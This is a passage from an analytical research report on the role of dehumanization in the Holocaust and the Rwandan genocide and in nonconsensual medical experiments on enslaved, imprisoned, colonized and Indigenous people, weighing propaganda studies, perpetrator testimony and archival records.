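Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews, most of them between 1941 and 1945. In Rwanda, Hutu soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 people, most of them members of the Tutsi minority, between April and July 1994. Propagandists in both countries compared the victims to vermin. Showing that the killers believed this, and that the belief moved them to kill, requires separate evidence, because propagandists and their listeners may not believe the propaganda, and a person who does believe it may still kill mainly out of fear of his neighbors.

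### Counting mental words in Nazi propaganda

In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere used an archive of Nazi speeches, posters, pamphlets and articles in English translation. A coder who did not know what the study was about picked out the passages that referred to Jews. These passages contained 57,011 words from 140 texts, covering 58 months between November 1927 and April 1945. Software counted how many of the words appeared on a list of 326 mental terms, which classes words such as "plan" and "think" as agency and words such as "hurt" and "enjoy" as experience.

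If denial of mind helped make mass killing possible, mental terms should have become rarer in propaganda about Jews before the killing began. The researchers dated its start to July 1941, when German forces moved from more limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians in Belarus and Lithuania. For comparison, they analyzed passages from the same propaganda that were not about Jews. The table gives the results in percentage points of all words.

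| | Passages about Jews | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Experience: monthly trend before July 1941 | −0.004 | +0.01 |
| Agency: monthly trend before July 1941 | −0.002 (not significant) | +0.01 |
| Experience: jump in July 1941 | +0.32 (not significant) | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Agency: jump in July 1941 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Agency: change in monthly trend afterwards | +0.01 (marginal) | −0.02 |

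Terms for experience clearly became rarer before the killing, falling by roughly six or seven words in every thousand over nearly 14 years. The trend for agency was not distinguishable from zero, so the results do not support the broader claim that propagandists increasingly denied that Jews had minds at all. The difference between the two trends is also uncertain, because their margins of error overlap.

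Experience terms became more common in passages that had nothing to do with Jews, which makes their decline in passages about Jews more convincing. Words for negative emotions showed no trend in the passages about Jews, so growing hostility is not an obvious explanation for the decline. The rise in agency terms is harder to interpret because they jumped by almost the same amount in both sets of passages when the mass killing began. Agency terms later became less common in the unrelated passages but apparently not in those about Jews.

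The archive has too little text to analyze for 152 of the 210 months in the period, including 81% of the months before July 1941. Landry told Newsweek (2022) that the shortage of material from before Hitler came to power was the most serious problem. With so few observations, a change in the kinds of text that survived could look like a change in how propagandists wrote.

Word counts also cannot show whose mind a passage describes, so a sentence about Germans suffering because of Jews would raise the score for experience. The list includes "evil" and "infernal" as agency terms, so part of the increase in agency is moral condemnation. Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive, which seems right.

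### Why a feared enemy needs a capable mind

To make Germans fear a Jewish plot, Nazi propagandists had to portray Jews as clever enough to carry one out. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and soon met serious setbacks, propagandists claimed that Jews were directing the Soviet war effort and plotting against Germany from within. A 1939 book quoted by J. Weekly had said that Jewry "grows and grows like weeds". Comparing Jews to weeds suggests that they spread, but not that they can run a foreign government or organize a conspiracy.

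Words for threat were more common after July 1941. Landry and colleagues call the result demonization, in which propagandists portray a group as highly capable but morally subhuman. They also suggest that blaming Jews may have comforted the many executioners disturbed by the shootings. Their data can't separate the two explanations, because the invasion and the mass killing began within weeks of each other.

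In a secret speech to SS generals in October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, said that Germans had the right to kill a people who wanted to kill them, and he also compared Jews to a bacillus. His audience already knew about the killing, so the speech is better evidence of what leaders believed than a propaganda poster is. But he was also justifying himself to men who had taken part.

### A German police battalion

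The historian Christopher Browning examined killers much further down the chain of command in *Ordinary Men* (1992). Reserve Police Battalion 101 consisted of about 500 men, many middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish town of Józefów. Witnesses remembered him weeping. He asked the men to think of the bombs falling on women and children in Germany, then offered to excuse any older men who did not feel up to the task. About a dozen stepped forward, and the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

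In his remark about the bombs, Trapp presented the shooting as retaliation, which implies that the victims shared in an enemy's guilt, something people would not normally attribute to vermin. One of his lieutenants later made elderly Jewish men crawl naked before a shooting. Critics of the dehumanization hypothesis cite this kind of humiliation as evidence that killers recognize a human mind in their victims.

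Browning relied on statements that 210 of the men gave to West German investigators, mostly in the 1960s. More men dropped out once the shooting started, but he estimates that at least 80% of those assigned to shoot continued. He thinks the main reason they killed was pressure to conform, since a man who refused left the shooting to his comrades and looked weak. He also thinks years of racist propaganda made it easier to go along, because the men already believed they owed nothing to Jews as outsiders to their community, which in this report's terms means they denied Jews moral standing.

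One policeman stopped shooting after he talked with a mother and daughter and learned that they were Germans from Kassel. He had presumably known that his earlier victims could suffer, and he seems to have stopped because he saw these two as his own people.

The men had reason to hide their hatred, because German law treated killing from racial hatred as murder. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same statements and concluded in 1996 that the men killed because they thought Jews deserved to die. PBS's *Worse Than War*, an excerpt from one of his later books, also rejects the belief that Holocaust perpetrators had to kill. Trapp's offer supports this view, and Browning shares it, but he and Goldhagen disagree about why so few men accepted the offer. Goldhagen's explanation depends on the killers thinking their victims guilty, so it does not make denial of mind any more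 important than Browning's does.

### Convicted killers in Rwanda

Hutu politicians had governed Rwanda since independence in 1962. In 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda. On April 6, 1994, someone shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists took control of the state and began the genocide while the war with the RPF resumed.

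In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus reports a 2002 survey of 210 randomly chosen perpetrators in 15 prisons, all of whom had confessed and been sentenced. Their stated motives included pressure and threats from other Hutu, obedience, fear in wartime, revenge, anger, personal rivalries, and a desire for loot or land. Most often, they said they had joined after someone recruited them in person. Local leaders and violent young men went from house to house, or found recruits at markets, bars and public meetings.

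According to Shaw's (2007) review of Straus's *The Order of Genocide* in *World Politics*, intimidation by other Hutu seems to have motivated most participants in the Rwandan genocide more than the rebels did, while the RPF threat and the president's assassination had more influence on local instigators. Straus attributes the genocide mainly to the war, a powerful state and an established system of ethnic classification, rather than to widespread hatred of Tutsi.

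These answers are better evidence of why men joined than of what they thought about Tutsi, since someone can kill under threat and also despise his victim. Omar McDoom studied four rural communities and surveyed two prefectures for *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (2005). He found that killers believed Tutsi had oppressed Hutu and were fighting to do so again. To believe this, they had to credit Tutsi with long memories and political aims.

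The clearest denial of mind comes from ten imprisoned men whom the journalist Jean Hatzfeld interviewed for *Machete Season* (2005). They were friends from the same area who had hunted Tutsi together in the marshes. One of them, Pio, said that when they found a Tutsi, "we no longer saw a human being". He explained that he meant a person with thoughts and feelings like their own, so he was describing a denial of both agency and experience. But another of the men could not forget the eyes of the first victim who had looked at him.

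Hatzfeld's interviews also contain accounts of greed. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, quotes one killer who found the work more productive than growing crops and another who mainly wanted to take sheet metal and cows. Ignoring the victims' minds may have made it easier for such men to kill, since Rai and colleagues found that denial of mind makes people more willing to harm for gain. Still, a group of ten friends cannot represent hundreds of thousands of perpetrators, and Pio was describing how he felt during the hunt, not what he had believed beforehand.

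Prisoners also have reasons to make excuses. *Techniques of Neutralization and Identity Work Among Accused Genocide Perpetrators*, by Bryant, Schimke and colleagues, shows how defendants at the international tribunal for Rwanda rationalized their actions. Many of the former perpetrators interviewed in Rwanda and Cambodia for Caspar's *Listening to the Perpetrators of Genocide* (2024) gave the obvious excuse that they were following orders. The men in Straus's survey could just as easily have blamed the radio, but about 85% of the 176 who answered the question said that it had not led them to take part. None named it as his most important reason. This makes it less likely that they were simply giving any available excuse.

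### The radio station and the hills

The broadcasts came mainly from Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which Hutu extremists founded in 1993. Its announcers called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Yanagizawa-Drott wanted to know how many people the station had led to take part in the violence. He could not simply compare areas with and without reception, because the founders may have placed their two transmitters near people who were already hostile to Tutsi.

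Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills to get around this problem. A hill between a transmitter and a village can block the signal, so only one of two neighboring villages may hear the station even if both are at the same altitude and distance from the transmitter. He used a detailed terrain map to predict how much of each of 1,065 villages had reception. He then compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 509,000 in all.

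Villages with full RTLM reception had an estimated 62 to 69% more participants than villages with none. Few villages had full reception, and a more typical difference in reception, one standard deviation, was associated with 12 to 13% more participants. Reception in nearby villages also increased militia violence, which suggests that militias recruited or inspired people beyond the places where the station could be heard. Combining the two effects, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of all participation, to RTLM. The estimated share is much larger for militia violence, at about 22,000 of 77,000 people.

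As a check, he repeated the analysis for Radio Rwanda, the state station, whose broadcasts were less extreme. Reception of that station had no significant effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the result.

The 10% covers everything that RTLM broadcast, and only part of that was dehumanizing language. Announcers called Tutsi *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. They also made clear that the authorities would not punish people for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and that Hutu who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. Mary Kimani analyzed recordings and found that the most common inflammatory statements concerned rebel atrocities, Tutsi conspiracies and the RPF's desire for power over the Hutu. Any of these messages could lead a listener to join an attack without believing that Tutsi had lesser minds.

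The word *inyenzi* is ambiguous because announcers used it for both the rebels and Tutsi in general. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* offers another explanation of how such words work: they make the group seem more objectionable. Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot separate the effect of the insult from the effects of fear and official permission.

### Challenges to the estimate

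Danning (2018) objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that reception is a poor measure of listening. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, but only about 20% of the population had RTLM reception by Yanagizawa-Drott's figures. People elsewhere in Africa commonly carried radios to work or listened in groups, and some Rwandans did too. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

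This makes the estimate less certain, but not necessarily too high. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, villages differed less in exposure than the map suggests. Hearing the station could then have had a larger effect than Yanagizawa-Drott calculated.

Danning also tested whether knowing a village's RTLM reception helped predict its violence. Given two random villages, the model correctly picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% without them. The sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no significant relationship between RTLM coverage and killing when she compared whole communes. These results are good reasons to treat the 10% estimate as rough, but they don't refute it. A cause of a tenth of the violence might improve predictions very little, and comparing whole communes discards the differences between neighboring villages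 that the estimate depends on.

Straus's main objection is that most of the killing took place in April, while the most extreme broadcasts he found generally came from mid-May or later. But he had only 34 transcripts, four of them from the first month of the genocide. Richards, Baele and Coan (2019), in *Studying “Radio Machete”*, point out that most research on the broadcasts uses translations and whatever recordings are available.

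The survey and the estimate are closer than they first appear, since about 15% of Straus's respondents said that radio had led them to take part and Yanagizawa-Drott's figure is 10%. Straus thinks broadcasts mainly encouraged committed extremists and signaled who held power, which would fit the larger effect on militias. He also argues that broadcasts mattered only because a war and a campaign of violence were already under way. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* notes that an estimate of the radio's effect cannot disprove that argument.

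### Leaders, propagandists and killers

Dehumanizing propaganda was not enough on its own to cause the Holocaust or the Rwandan genocide. Nazi propagandists had described Jews in dehumanizing terms for years before July 1941, but German forces began systematic mass shootings only with the invasion of the Soviet Union. Shaw reports that only 14 to 17% of Hutu men took part in the Rwandan genocide.

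Killers did not always have to deny that their victims were human or had minds. Rwandan militias and soldiers also killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the extremists, and regarded them as traitors. Without any dehumanization, leaders might have found it harder to win public cooperation, but evidence from these two cases cannot settle whether either genocide could still have happened.

In the Holocaust, the evidence of dehumanization is strongest for leaders and propagandists, who combined talk of disease with claims that Jews were a cunning enemy. Their words probably affected some Germans more than others. Danning cites Adena and colleagues (2015), who found that Nazi radio propaganda increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of antisemitism and reduced them where antisemitism had been weak. Among the men of Battalion 101, the belief that Jews had no moral claim on them probably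 made it easier to follow their comrades.

It is unclear from the Rwandan evidence whether national leaders doubted that Tutsi had full minds. They had political reasons to kill, and they targeted their Hutu rivals first. RTLM's broadcasters probably contributed to the violence, but nobody has shown how much of their influence came from dehumanizing language. Fear and pressure from other Hutu are better supported than dehumanization as motives for ordinary killers. Some killers stopped seeing Tutsi as people with thoughts and feelings, but the sociologist Aliza Luft argues that this often happened after they had begun killing.

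## Medical experiments on enslaved, imprisoned and colonized people without their consent

In 1721, doctors in England tried smallpox inoculation on several prisoners and abandoned children before giving it to the royal family. They put material from smallpox scabs under the subjects' skin and later exposed them to the disease. None of them caught it, and members of the royal family then had the same treatment, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. Nobody proposed testing the procedure on the royal family first, even though the results could reassure them only if their bodies worked like the prisoners' bodies.

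Later experimenters also had to regard enslaved, imprisoned and colonized people as biologically human, because they expected results from them to hold for everyone. Yet they denied them moral standing by treating these people's consent as unnecessary. Some researchers wrote about whether their subjects could feel pain or understand what was happening, and the records on these points differ from case to case.

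### Smallpox inoculation on plantations

John Quier, a British doctor in rural Jamaica, carried out smallpox experiments on 850 enslaved people, according to Stanford News (2017). Slaveholders decided to have the people they owned inoculated during an epidemic in 1768, and employed Quier to do it. Inoculation could protect a person for life, but Quier also used the work to answer questions that interested doctors elsewhere, such as whether it was safe to inoculate pregnant women, newborn babies and people who already had another disease. Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Secret Cures of Slaves* lists his work under "exploitative experiments", along with James Thomson's inoculations of enslaved people in Jamaica with yaws, a disfiguring infection.

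In the earlier *Medical Experimentation and Race in the Eighteenth-century Atlantic World* (Schiebinger, 2013), the historian Londa Schiebinger, who wrote that book, described the dilemma such doctors faced. European naturalists were increasingly emphasizing racial differences, while doctors who tested treatments had to assume that human bodies were interchangeable. According to a Grantome summary of her research, doubts about whether results from Africans applied to Europeans first arose in Jamaica in the 1760s and concerned women's bodies. A doctor could settle these doubts about the usefulness of the results by deciding that the bodies were alike after all, without asking an enslaved woman whether she agreed to take part.

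Schiebinger also found that experimenters mostly treated their subjects with extreme care, because subjects were scarce. Experimenters could take such care without recognizing an enslaved person's moral standing, since her owner had a financial reason to keep her alive. *In arms and on slides* (Brizola and Santos, 2026) describes a similar mixture of motives in colonial Brazil, where slaveholders seeking protection against smallpox had enslaved boys inoculated and vaccinated. The boys may well have benefited, but it was the slaveholders who initiated the procedures.

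### Sims's operations in Alabama

Between 1845 and 1849, the surgeon James Marion Sims operated on enslaved women with vesicovaginal fistulas in a small hospital in Alabama. These fistulas are holes between the bladder and the vagina that a difficult birth can cause. Women with this injury leaked urine constantly, and some had to live apart from others because of the smell. Sims named only three of his patients, Anarcha, Betsey and Lucy. The historian Cooper Owens (2017), in *Medical Bondage*, counts about nine others, while *Honoring the enslaved African American foremothers of modern women's health* puts the total at up to sixteen. Sims operated on Anarcha 30 times, according to *The Legacy of James Marion Sims*.

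Sims first operated on Lucy, who was eighteen. He invited about a dozen doctors to watch. According to the New-York Historical Society, she knelt naked on the table while two assistants held her, and she was conscious throughout the operation, which took about an hour. The operation failed, and a device Sims had placed in her bladder caused a severe infection.

In his autobiography, Sims wrote that Lucy bore the operation with "great heroism and bravery" and that during the infection her "agony was extreme". He clearly believed that she could suffer, since a painless operation would not have required heroism. A biographer later claimed that Lucy had taken opium during the operation, but *…file past the hanging sheet…*, a set of notes on the sources for a book about Anarcha, points out that Sims did not say so.

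In the 1850s Sims wrote that he had agreed to operate only if his patients fully consented. But in his autobiography he describes bargaining with their owners. He asked for Anarcha and Betsey "for experiment", promised not to endanger their lives and offered to keep them at his own expense. At Sims's funeral in 1883, a leading obstetrician praised the women's "willing sufferings". Cooper Owens argues that Sims experimented on them because their masters permitted it, and that informed consent did not exist for enslaved patients.

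Sims's defenders, including Wall (2018) in *J. Marion Sims and the Vesicovaginal Fistula*, say critics underrate how much women suffered from fistulas and ignore how controversial anesthesia was in its early years. *Surgical experimentation by John Marion Sims in the pre-anaesthetic era* (2020) separates the charge that enslaved women could not freely consent from the charge that the surgery amounted to deliberate torture.

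The defense of Sims is much stronger against the charge of torture. Surgeons began to use ether widely only after a public demonstration in October 1846, and by then Sims had already started operating on enslaved women. He continued without it until 1849. But in 1857, when he was treating white women in New York, he said he still did not use anesthetics for this operation because it was not painful enough to justify the risk. So he did not reserve surgery without anesthetic for Black patients, although he had formed his opinion of the pain by operating on enslaved women.

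The defense is much weaker against the charge about consent. Lucy and the others probably wanted a cure very much and may have agreed to many of the operations. But a woman who wants a cure may still want to stop after ten failed operations, and Anarcha had no legal right to refuse the eleventh.

After local white support for the research faded, Sims trained the women to assist in one another's operations. Cooper Owens thinks they came to know more about repairing fistulas than most American doctors. Sims relied on their intelligence in the operating room at a time when doctors commonly considered Black women inferior to white women, though of the same species. He made use of the women's agency but gave them no say over their own treatment, much as Southern judges recognized an enslaved person's will only in criminal cases.

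### Doctors' claims that Black people felt less pain

The belief that Black people were less sensitive to pain appears more clearly in general medical writing than in Sims's account of Lucy. The English physician Charles White wrote that a Black person "would almost disregard" what would cause a white man "insupportable pain". Samuel Cartwright made a similar claim about people whipped by overseers.

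Cooper Owens argues that doctors believed Black patients felt pain, but less severely. One sign of this is that surgeons continued to restrain them. Sims had two men hold Lucy down, which he would have had little need to do if he had believed she would almost disregard the knife.

Some quotations in this history are ambiguous. In the early 1800s the Kentucky surgeon Ephraim McDowell reported removing diseased ovaries from several women, all but one of them Black. The British surgeon James Johnson wrote that he was less surprised by McDowell's success because Black women could bear cutting with nearly "as much impunity as dogs and rabbits". The comparison is degrading, but "impunity" may refer to surviving the operation rather than to not feeling it.

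Cooper Owens notes that using the same operations on Black and white women should have made surgeons question their belief in biological difference. But the practice and the belief do not strictly contradict each other, since a doctor could believe that Black women had duller nerves but tissues that healed like anyone else's. Holding both beliefs made the surgery seem less cruel while leaving the results valid for white patients. An illustration of Sims's operation published in 1862 shows a clothed white patient and a white nurse. The belief that Black people feel less pain outlasted slavery, and modern studies still find traces of it among American medical trainees.

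### Prisoners in German and Japanese custody

Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues (2016), in *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*, tried to identify everyone researchers used without consent under Nazi rule. They linked camp records, compensation files and court documents, confirming 15,754 victims and listing another 12,005 they had not yet confirmed. Of the confirmed victims, 383 died during the procedures and 781 died or were killed afterwards. Researchers also used the bodies of 2,956 people, many of them murdered psychiatric patients or executed prisoners. Most victims survived, but many had lifelong disabilities.

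Much of the research was for the armed forces. Doctors at the Dachau concentration camp exposed prisoners to extreme cold and low air pressure to learn what German airmen could survive. Claus Schilling infected at least 1,091 people there with malaria and tested combinations of drugs on them. Leon Michałowski, a Polish priest, was a subject of the malaria research in August 1942 and of the freezing experiments two months later. The air force could use the freezing results only if his body reacted to cold as a pilot's would.

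At Buchenwald, the SS doctor Erwin Ding tested typhus vaccines on prisoners and published a paper whose title referred to the vaccines' protective effect "in humans". *The Lancet* reviewed it in December 1943. According to *Before thalidomide*, the reviewer noticed that Ding knew the exact day several hundred people had been infected, and left readers to "make their own deductions". For the purpose of testing a vaccine, the prisoners were ordinary human subjects, so Ding could present them that way.

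Other Nazi research looked for differences between supposed races. Weindling and colleagues have identified 618 of the twins Josef Mengele studied at Auschwitz, and anthropologists examined at least 21,498 Roma and Sinti. An assumption that people are biologically the same therefore explains the drug and vaccine trials better than it explains this research.

Racial ideology does not explain the choice of every victim either. About 20% of the confirmed victims are recorded as Jewish, although the ethnicity of many others is unknown. The victims also included Polish Catholics, thousands of Germans, a Swiss conscientious objector and captured British commandos. Researchers used people who were held in camps and hospitals and could not leave.

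The perpetrators killed some survivors to stop them from testifying. A witness must be able to understand, remember and explain what happened, so these killings are good evidence that the perpetrators recognized their victims' agency. At his trial, Schilling asked to continue his malaria research on volunteers, so he evidently knew how a volunteer differed from the people he had been using.

Japan's Unit 731, an army research unit in occupied China, carried out comparable experiments until 1945. *History of Human Challenge Studies* describes how the German and Japanese wartime programs infected prisoners with diseases such as plague, cholera and anthrax, did not let them refuse and dissected some of them alive. Estimates based on testimony at a 1949 Soviet trial suggest that about 3,000 people died at Unit 731's main site, but the unit destroyed most of its records.

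Staff at Japan's Unit 731 called the prisoners they experimented on *maruta*, meaning "logs". This is one of the clearest cases of researchers referring to people as objects, although the word is said to have started as a joke about the unit's cover story that its compound was a lumber mill. Whatever the staff meant by it, the prisoners were useful to them only because they were human. American officials wanted the unit's data for the same reason and gave its leaders immunity from prosecution. One of the American investigators wrote in 1947 that American laboratories could not have obtained such information because of "scruples attached to human experimentation".

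### Whether a prisoner's signature was consent

American prison researchers usually asked their subjects to sign a form. From 1944, scientists from the University of Chicago infected more than 400 men at Stateville, a prison in Illinois, with malaria to test drugs for soldiers. The men signed forms accepting the risk, received payment and could hope for earlier parole. At the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors, defense lawyers cited Stateville as evidence that Americans also experimented on prisoners. The comparison is weak because men at Stateville could decline and stay in their cells, an option prisoners at Dachau did not have.

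Prison research became more commercial after the war. Albert Kligman, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran experiments at Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia from 1951 to 1974. He tested skin products and, for Dow Chemical, put the toxic chemical dioxin on the skin of about 70 men. He told a newspaper that on his first visit he had seen "acres of skin", and compared himself to a farmer seeing a fertile field. Kligman depended on prisoners' skin reacting as customers' skin would. His remark leaves out the prisoners' minds rather than denying that they had any. Lantos and Harris describe a similar everyday failure to notice a mind.

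Two dermatologists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Howard Maibach and William Epstein, ran similar experiments at a state prison hospital in Vacaville in the 1960s and 1970s. At least 2,600 men took part in the experiments there, some of which involved applying pesticides to the men's skin or injecting the pesticides into their bodies. UCSF apologized in December 2022, a few months after the city of Philadelphia apologized for the experiments at Holmesburg.

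A signature on a consent form shows that someone made a choice, but not what he knew or what would have happened if he had refused. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* lists what American prisoners gained by taking part in experiments, including money, early parole and time away from the cell block with medical staff who treated them better than many guards did. In a 1968 study, prisoners were more willing than professionals such as doctors and lawyers to join experiments with germs or toxins. The prisoners said that taking part gave them a protected position in the prison and contact with doctors who cared about them.

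Payment alone does not make consent invalid, since people outside prison also join medical studies for money. The more serious problem is that a prison controls what a man loses by refusing. If he volunteers because research subjects are safer from violence, the researchers benefit from the prison's failure to protect him. The choice was even starker for the condemned prisoners of 1721, who agreed to inoculation in return for a pardon.

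But a rule that no prisoner can consent would also deny agency, because it would treat competent adults as unable to decide for themselves. Some of the Stateville prisoners said they wanted to help the war effort, and there is no good reason to dismiss this. Their signatures are better evidence of consent than those from Holmesburg, where many men later said nobody had told them what researchers were putting on their skin.

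### Colonial medicine in Africa and the Philippines

Between 1901 and 1913, fifteen medical missions went to Africa to study sleeping sickness, according to *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940*. The disease had killed hundreds of thousands of people and is nearly always fatal without treatment. In 1906 and 1907, the German bacteriologist Robert Koch tested atoxyl on patients on the Ssese Islands in Lake Victoria. Atoxyl was an arsenic drug, named in the belief that it was not very toxic. *The history of African trypanosomiasis* reports that 22 of his 1,622 patients developed atrophy of the optic nerve, which causes blindness.

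According to *Robert Koch*, Koch's team experimented on local people without their informed consent or understanding. Koch had a medical reason to risk a dangerous drug against a deadly disease, and he recorded the damage the drug caused. The trial shows that he disregarded consent, but not that he thought Africans suffered or understood less than Europeans.

*Addressing historical biases and the limits of biomedical commodities* quotes the doctors Kinghorn and Montgomery, who examined 9,005 people during an expedition of 1907–1908. They found swollen glands in 1,878 and punctured the neck glands of as many as they could, apparently without concern for whether those people wanted it. They wrote that they could now "weed out the infected", and that the territory's commercial success would depend partly on such measures. They described Africans as sources of infection and, indirectly, as a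 workforce.

In November 1906, the American doctor Richard Strong gave an experimental cholera vaccine to 24 men in Bilibid Prison in Manila, which was then under American rule. Plague bacteria had contaminated the vaccine, and 13 of the men died. The contamination was an accident, but Strong had not asked the men whether they wanted the vaccine. An official committee criticized him for this, so at least some colonial officials already thought he should have asked. He kept his post and later became a professor at Harvard.

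### Hungry communities and schools in Canada

In March 1942, Percy Moore, who ran medical services for Canada's Indian Affairs Branch, and the nutrition expert Frederick Tisdall led a team that visited Cree communities in northern Manitoba. The team reported that many people who were going about their work were so sick that "if they were white people, they would be in bed" and demanding care. In *Administering Colonial Science*, the historian Mosby (2013) points out that the team's own figures put the average diet at 1,470 calories a day for much of the year. Researchers in Minnesota later used a diet of 1,570 calories a day to induce starvation in volunteers.

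Chief Andrew Crate of Norway House told the team that people were going hungry because fur and game were scarce and the government refused relief to able-bodied men. Cree leaders asked for fishing reserves and larger rations for the old and destitute. The team instead set up a vitamin trial, giving supplements to 125 of 300 malnourished people and using the rest as a control group.

These researchers suggested that "shiftlessness, indolence" and other traits that white Canadians considered hereditary in the Cree might be effects of malnutrition. This theory was less racist than the one it replaced, and it made the trial more widely useful, because nutrition experts wanted to know what vitamins did for people in general. But although the researchers believed that the Cree were biologically like other Canadians, they did not treat the Cree's consent as necessary.

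From 1948 to 1952, Canada's federal nutrition director, Lionel Pett, experimented on nearly 1,000 children at six residential schools, where the government sent Indigenous children to assimilate them. Inspectors had already found that the schools' food was inadequate. At the Alberni school in British Columbia, for two years Pett kept children on 8 ounces of milk a day, less than half the recommended amount, to measure the effect of then tripling it. At Shubenacadie in Nova Scotia, some children received vitamin C and others a placebo. St. Paul's in Alberta served as a control, so the researchers left its poor menu unchanged.

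At St. Mary's in Ontario, children ate a fortified flour that Canadian law banned from sale outside Newfoundland. Anemia increased, and Pett made plans to try the flour again at Shubenacadie. The researchers also asked dentists to withhold some treatments, such as fluoride, because healthier teeth and gums would have interfered with the results.

The Canadian documents openly describe Indigenous people as lacking understanding. In 1941 Moore wrote that "the Indian" often has the "psychology of a child", and advised against letting him overhear discussion of procedures he did not understand. Cameron Corrigan, who ran the Manitoba trial, wrote that an Indian "cannot be trusted to take medicine intelligently". Participants in that trial had increasingly stopped taking their supplements, and Mosby suspects that Corrigan's remark was connected to this, in which case Corrigan mistook a refusal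 for a lack of intelligence.

In 1952, children at Alberni wrote letters to the researchers, probably on a teacher's instructions. The letters show that some of the children had tried hard to follow what was happening. One girl wrote that she had not understood the doctor's words, although she "was listening very carefully too". Several assured the staff that the needles had not hurt much. Another child thanked the doctors and nurses for what they had done "to us all" and then changed it to "for us".

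When a journalist questioned Pett in 2000, he maintained that the experiments had been ethical and said he had shared the findings with the schools. Mosby notes that few written rules governed research in the 1940s and that the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which required consent, had little effect on North American practice. The lack of consent alone therefore does not show that Pett valued Indigenous children less than others. But he chose them because years of government neglect had already left them malnourished, and as wards of the state they had little say in whether they took part.

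Officials could apply the same standard to Indigenous and white people. In 1945 the Department of Agriculture rejected a blood sausage that Moore had developed for Indigenous communities, saying it could not justify allowing them a product it would not release to white people. The Canadian Medical Association apologized in 2024 for the medical profession's treatment of Indigenous peoples, including experiments.

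### The syphilis studies in Alabama and Guatemala

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed 399 Black men with syphilis and 201 without it around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the effects of the untreated disease. Staff told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". A letter offered them "special free treatment" that was actually a painful diagnostic spinal tap. Doctors continued to withhold effective treatment after penicillin became available in the 1940s.

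The study relied on autopsies, and one of its doctors, Oliver Wenger, wrote in 1933 that "we have no further interest in these patients until they die". John Heller, a senior official who had worked on the study, later said that the men had been "clinical material, not sick people". Heller's description comes close to explicitly denying that the men had moral standing, since doctors have duties to sick people that they do not have to material.

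The Tuskegee study is a poor example of researchers treating Black and white people as biologically the same. Many doctors at the time believed that syphilis affected the two groups differently, and the study's planners wanted to compare the men with white patients in an earlier Norwegian study. The planners still had to assume that the groups were similar enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

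The same agency also deliberately infected people in Guatemala between 1946 and 1948. A US presidential commission reported in 2011 that researchers led by John Cutler had exposed 1,308 prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to syphilis, gonorrhea or chancroid, another sexually transmitted disease. Berta, a patient in a psychiatric hospital, had already been infected with syphilis when Cutler noted that she seemed about to die. That day he put pus from a man with gonorrhea into her eyes and infected her with syphilis again. She died a few days later.

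The commission compared this work with an earlier study in Terre Haute, Indiana, where Cutler and some of the same colleagues tried to infect prisoners with gonorrhea in 1943 and 1944. They explained that study to the prisoners and had volunteers sign agreements. In Guatemala they mostly did neither, and they kept the work secret. In 1948, one of Cutler's superiors wrote to him that he was uneasy about the psychiatric patients, because they could not consent, and that there would be trouble if an outside organization found out.

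The customs of the period cannot explain this difference, because the researchers had followed a stricter custom three years earlier. They may have thought less of Guatemalans, or simply thought a scandal was less likely abroad. Either way, they sought consent where they expected to be held accountable for not getting it. The United States apologized to Guatemala in 2010.

### Which denials the documents show

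The table lists the clearest denial in each case, judging by what the researchers wrote and did.

| Experiments | Clearest denial | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamaica, 1768 | Standing | Slaveholders decided who took part |
| Alabama, 1845–1849 | Standing | Sims borrowed patients from their owners, but recorded Lucy's agony |
| Ssese Islands, 1906–1907 | None beyond indifference | Koch recorded the harm but did not seek informed consent |
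| Manila, 1906 | None beyond indifference | Strong did not ask the prisoners |
| Tuskegee, 1932–1972 | Standing | "Clinical material, not sick people" |
| Nazi camps, mainly 1942–1945 | Standing | Researchers used prisoners by force and had some killed as possible witnesses |
| Unit 731, until 1945 | Standing | Staff called prisoners "logs" |
| Canada, 1942–1952 | Understanding and standing | "Psychology of a child" |
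| Stateville, from 1944 | None clear | Prisoners signed, with incentives |
| Guatemala, 1946–1948 | Standing | Researchers had sought consent in Indiana |
| Holmesburg and Vacaville, 1951 to the 1970s | None beyond indifference | "Acres of skin" |

Denial of pain is not the clearest denial in any of these cases. This is somewhat surprising, because experiments by Rai and colleagues suggest that overlooking other people's capacity to suffer makes it easier to harm them for gain. But the records are a poor test of that idea, because medical reports seldom discuss what patients feel. A researcher who never thought about his subjects' pain would leave it out of his report, and so would one who had decided that they felt little.

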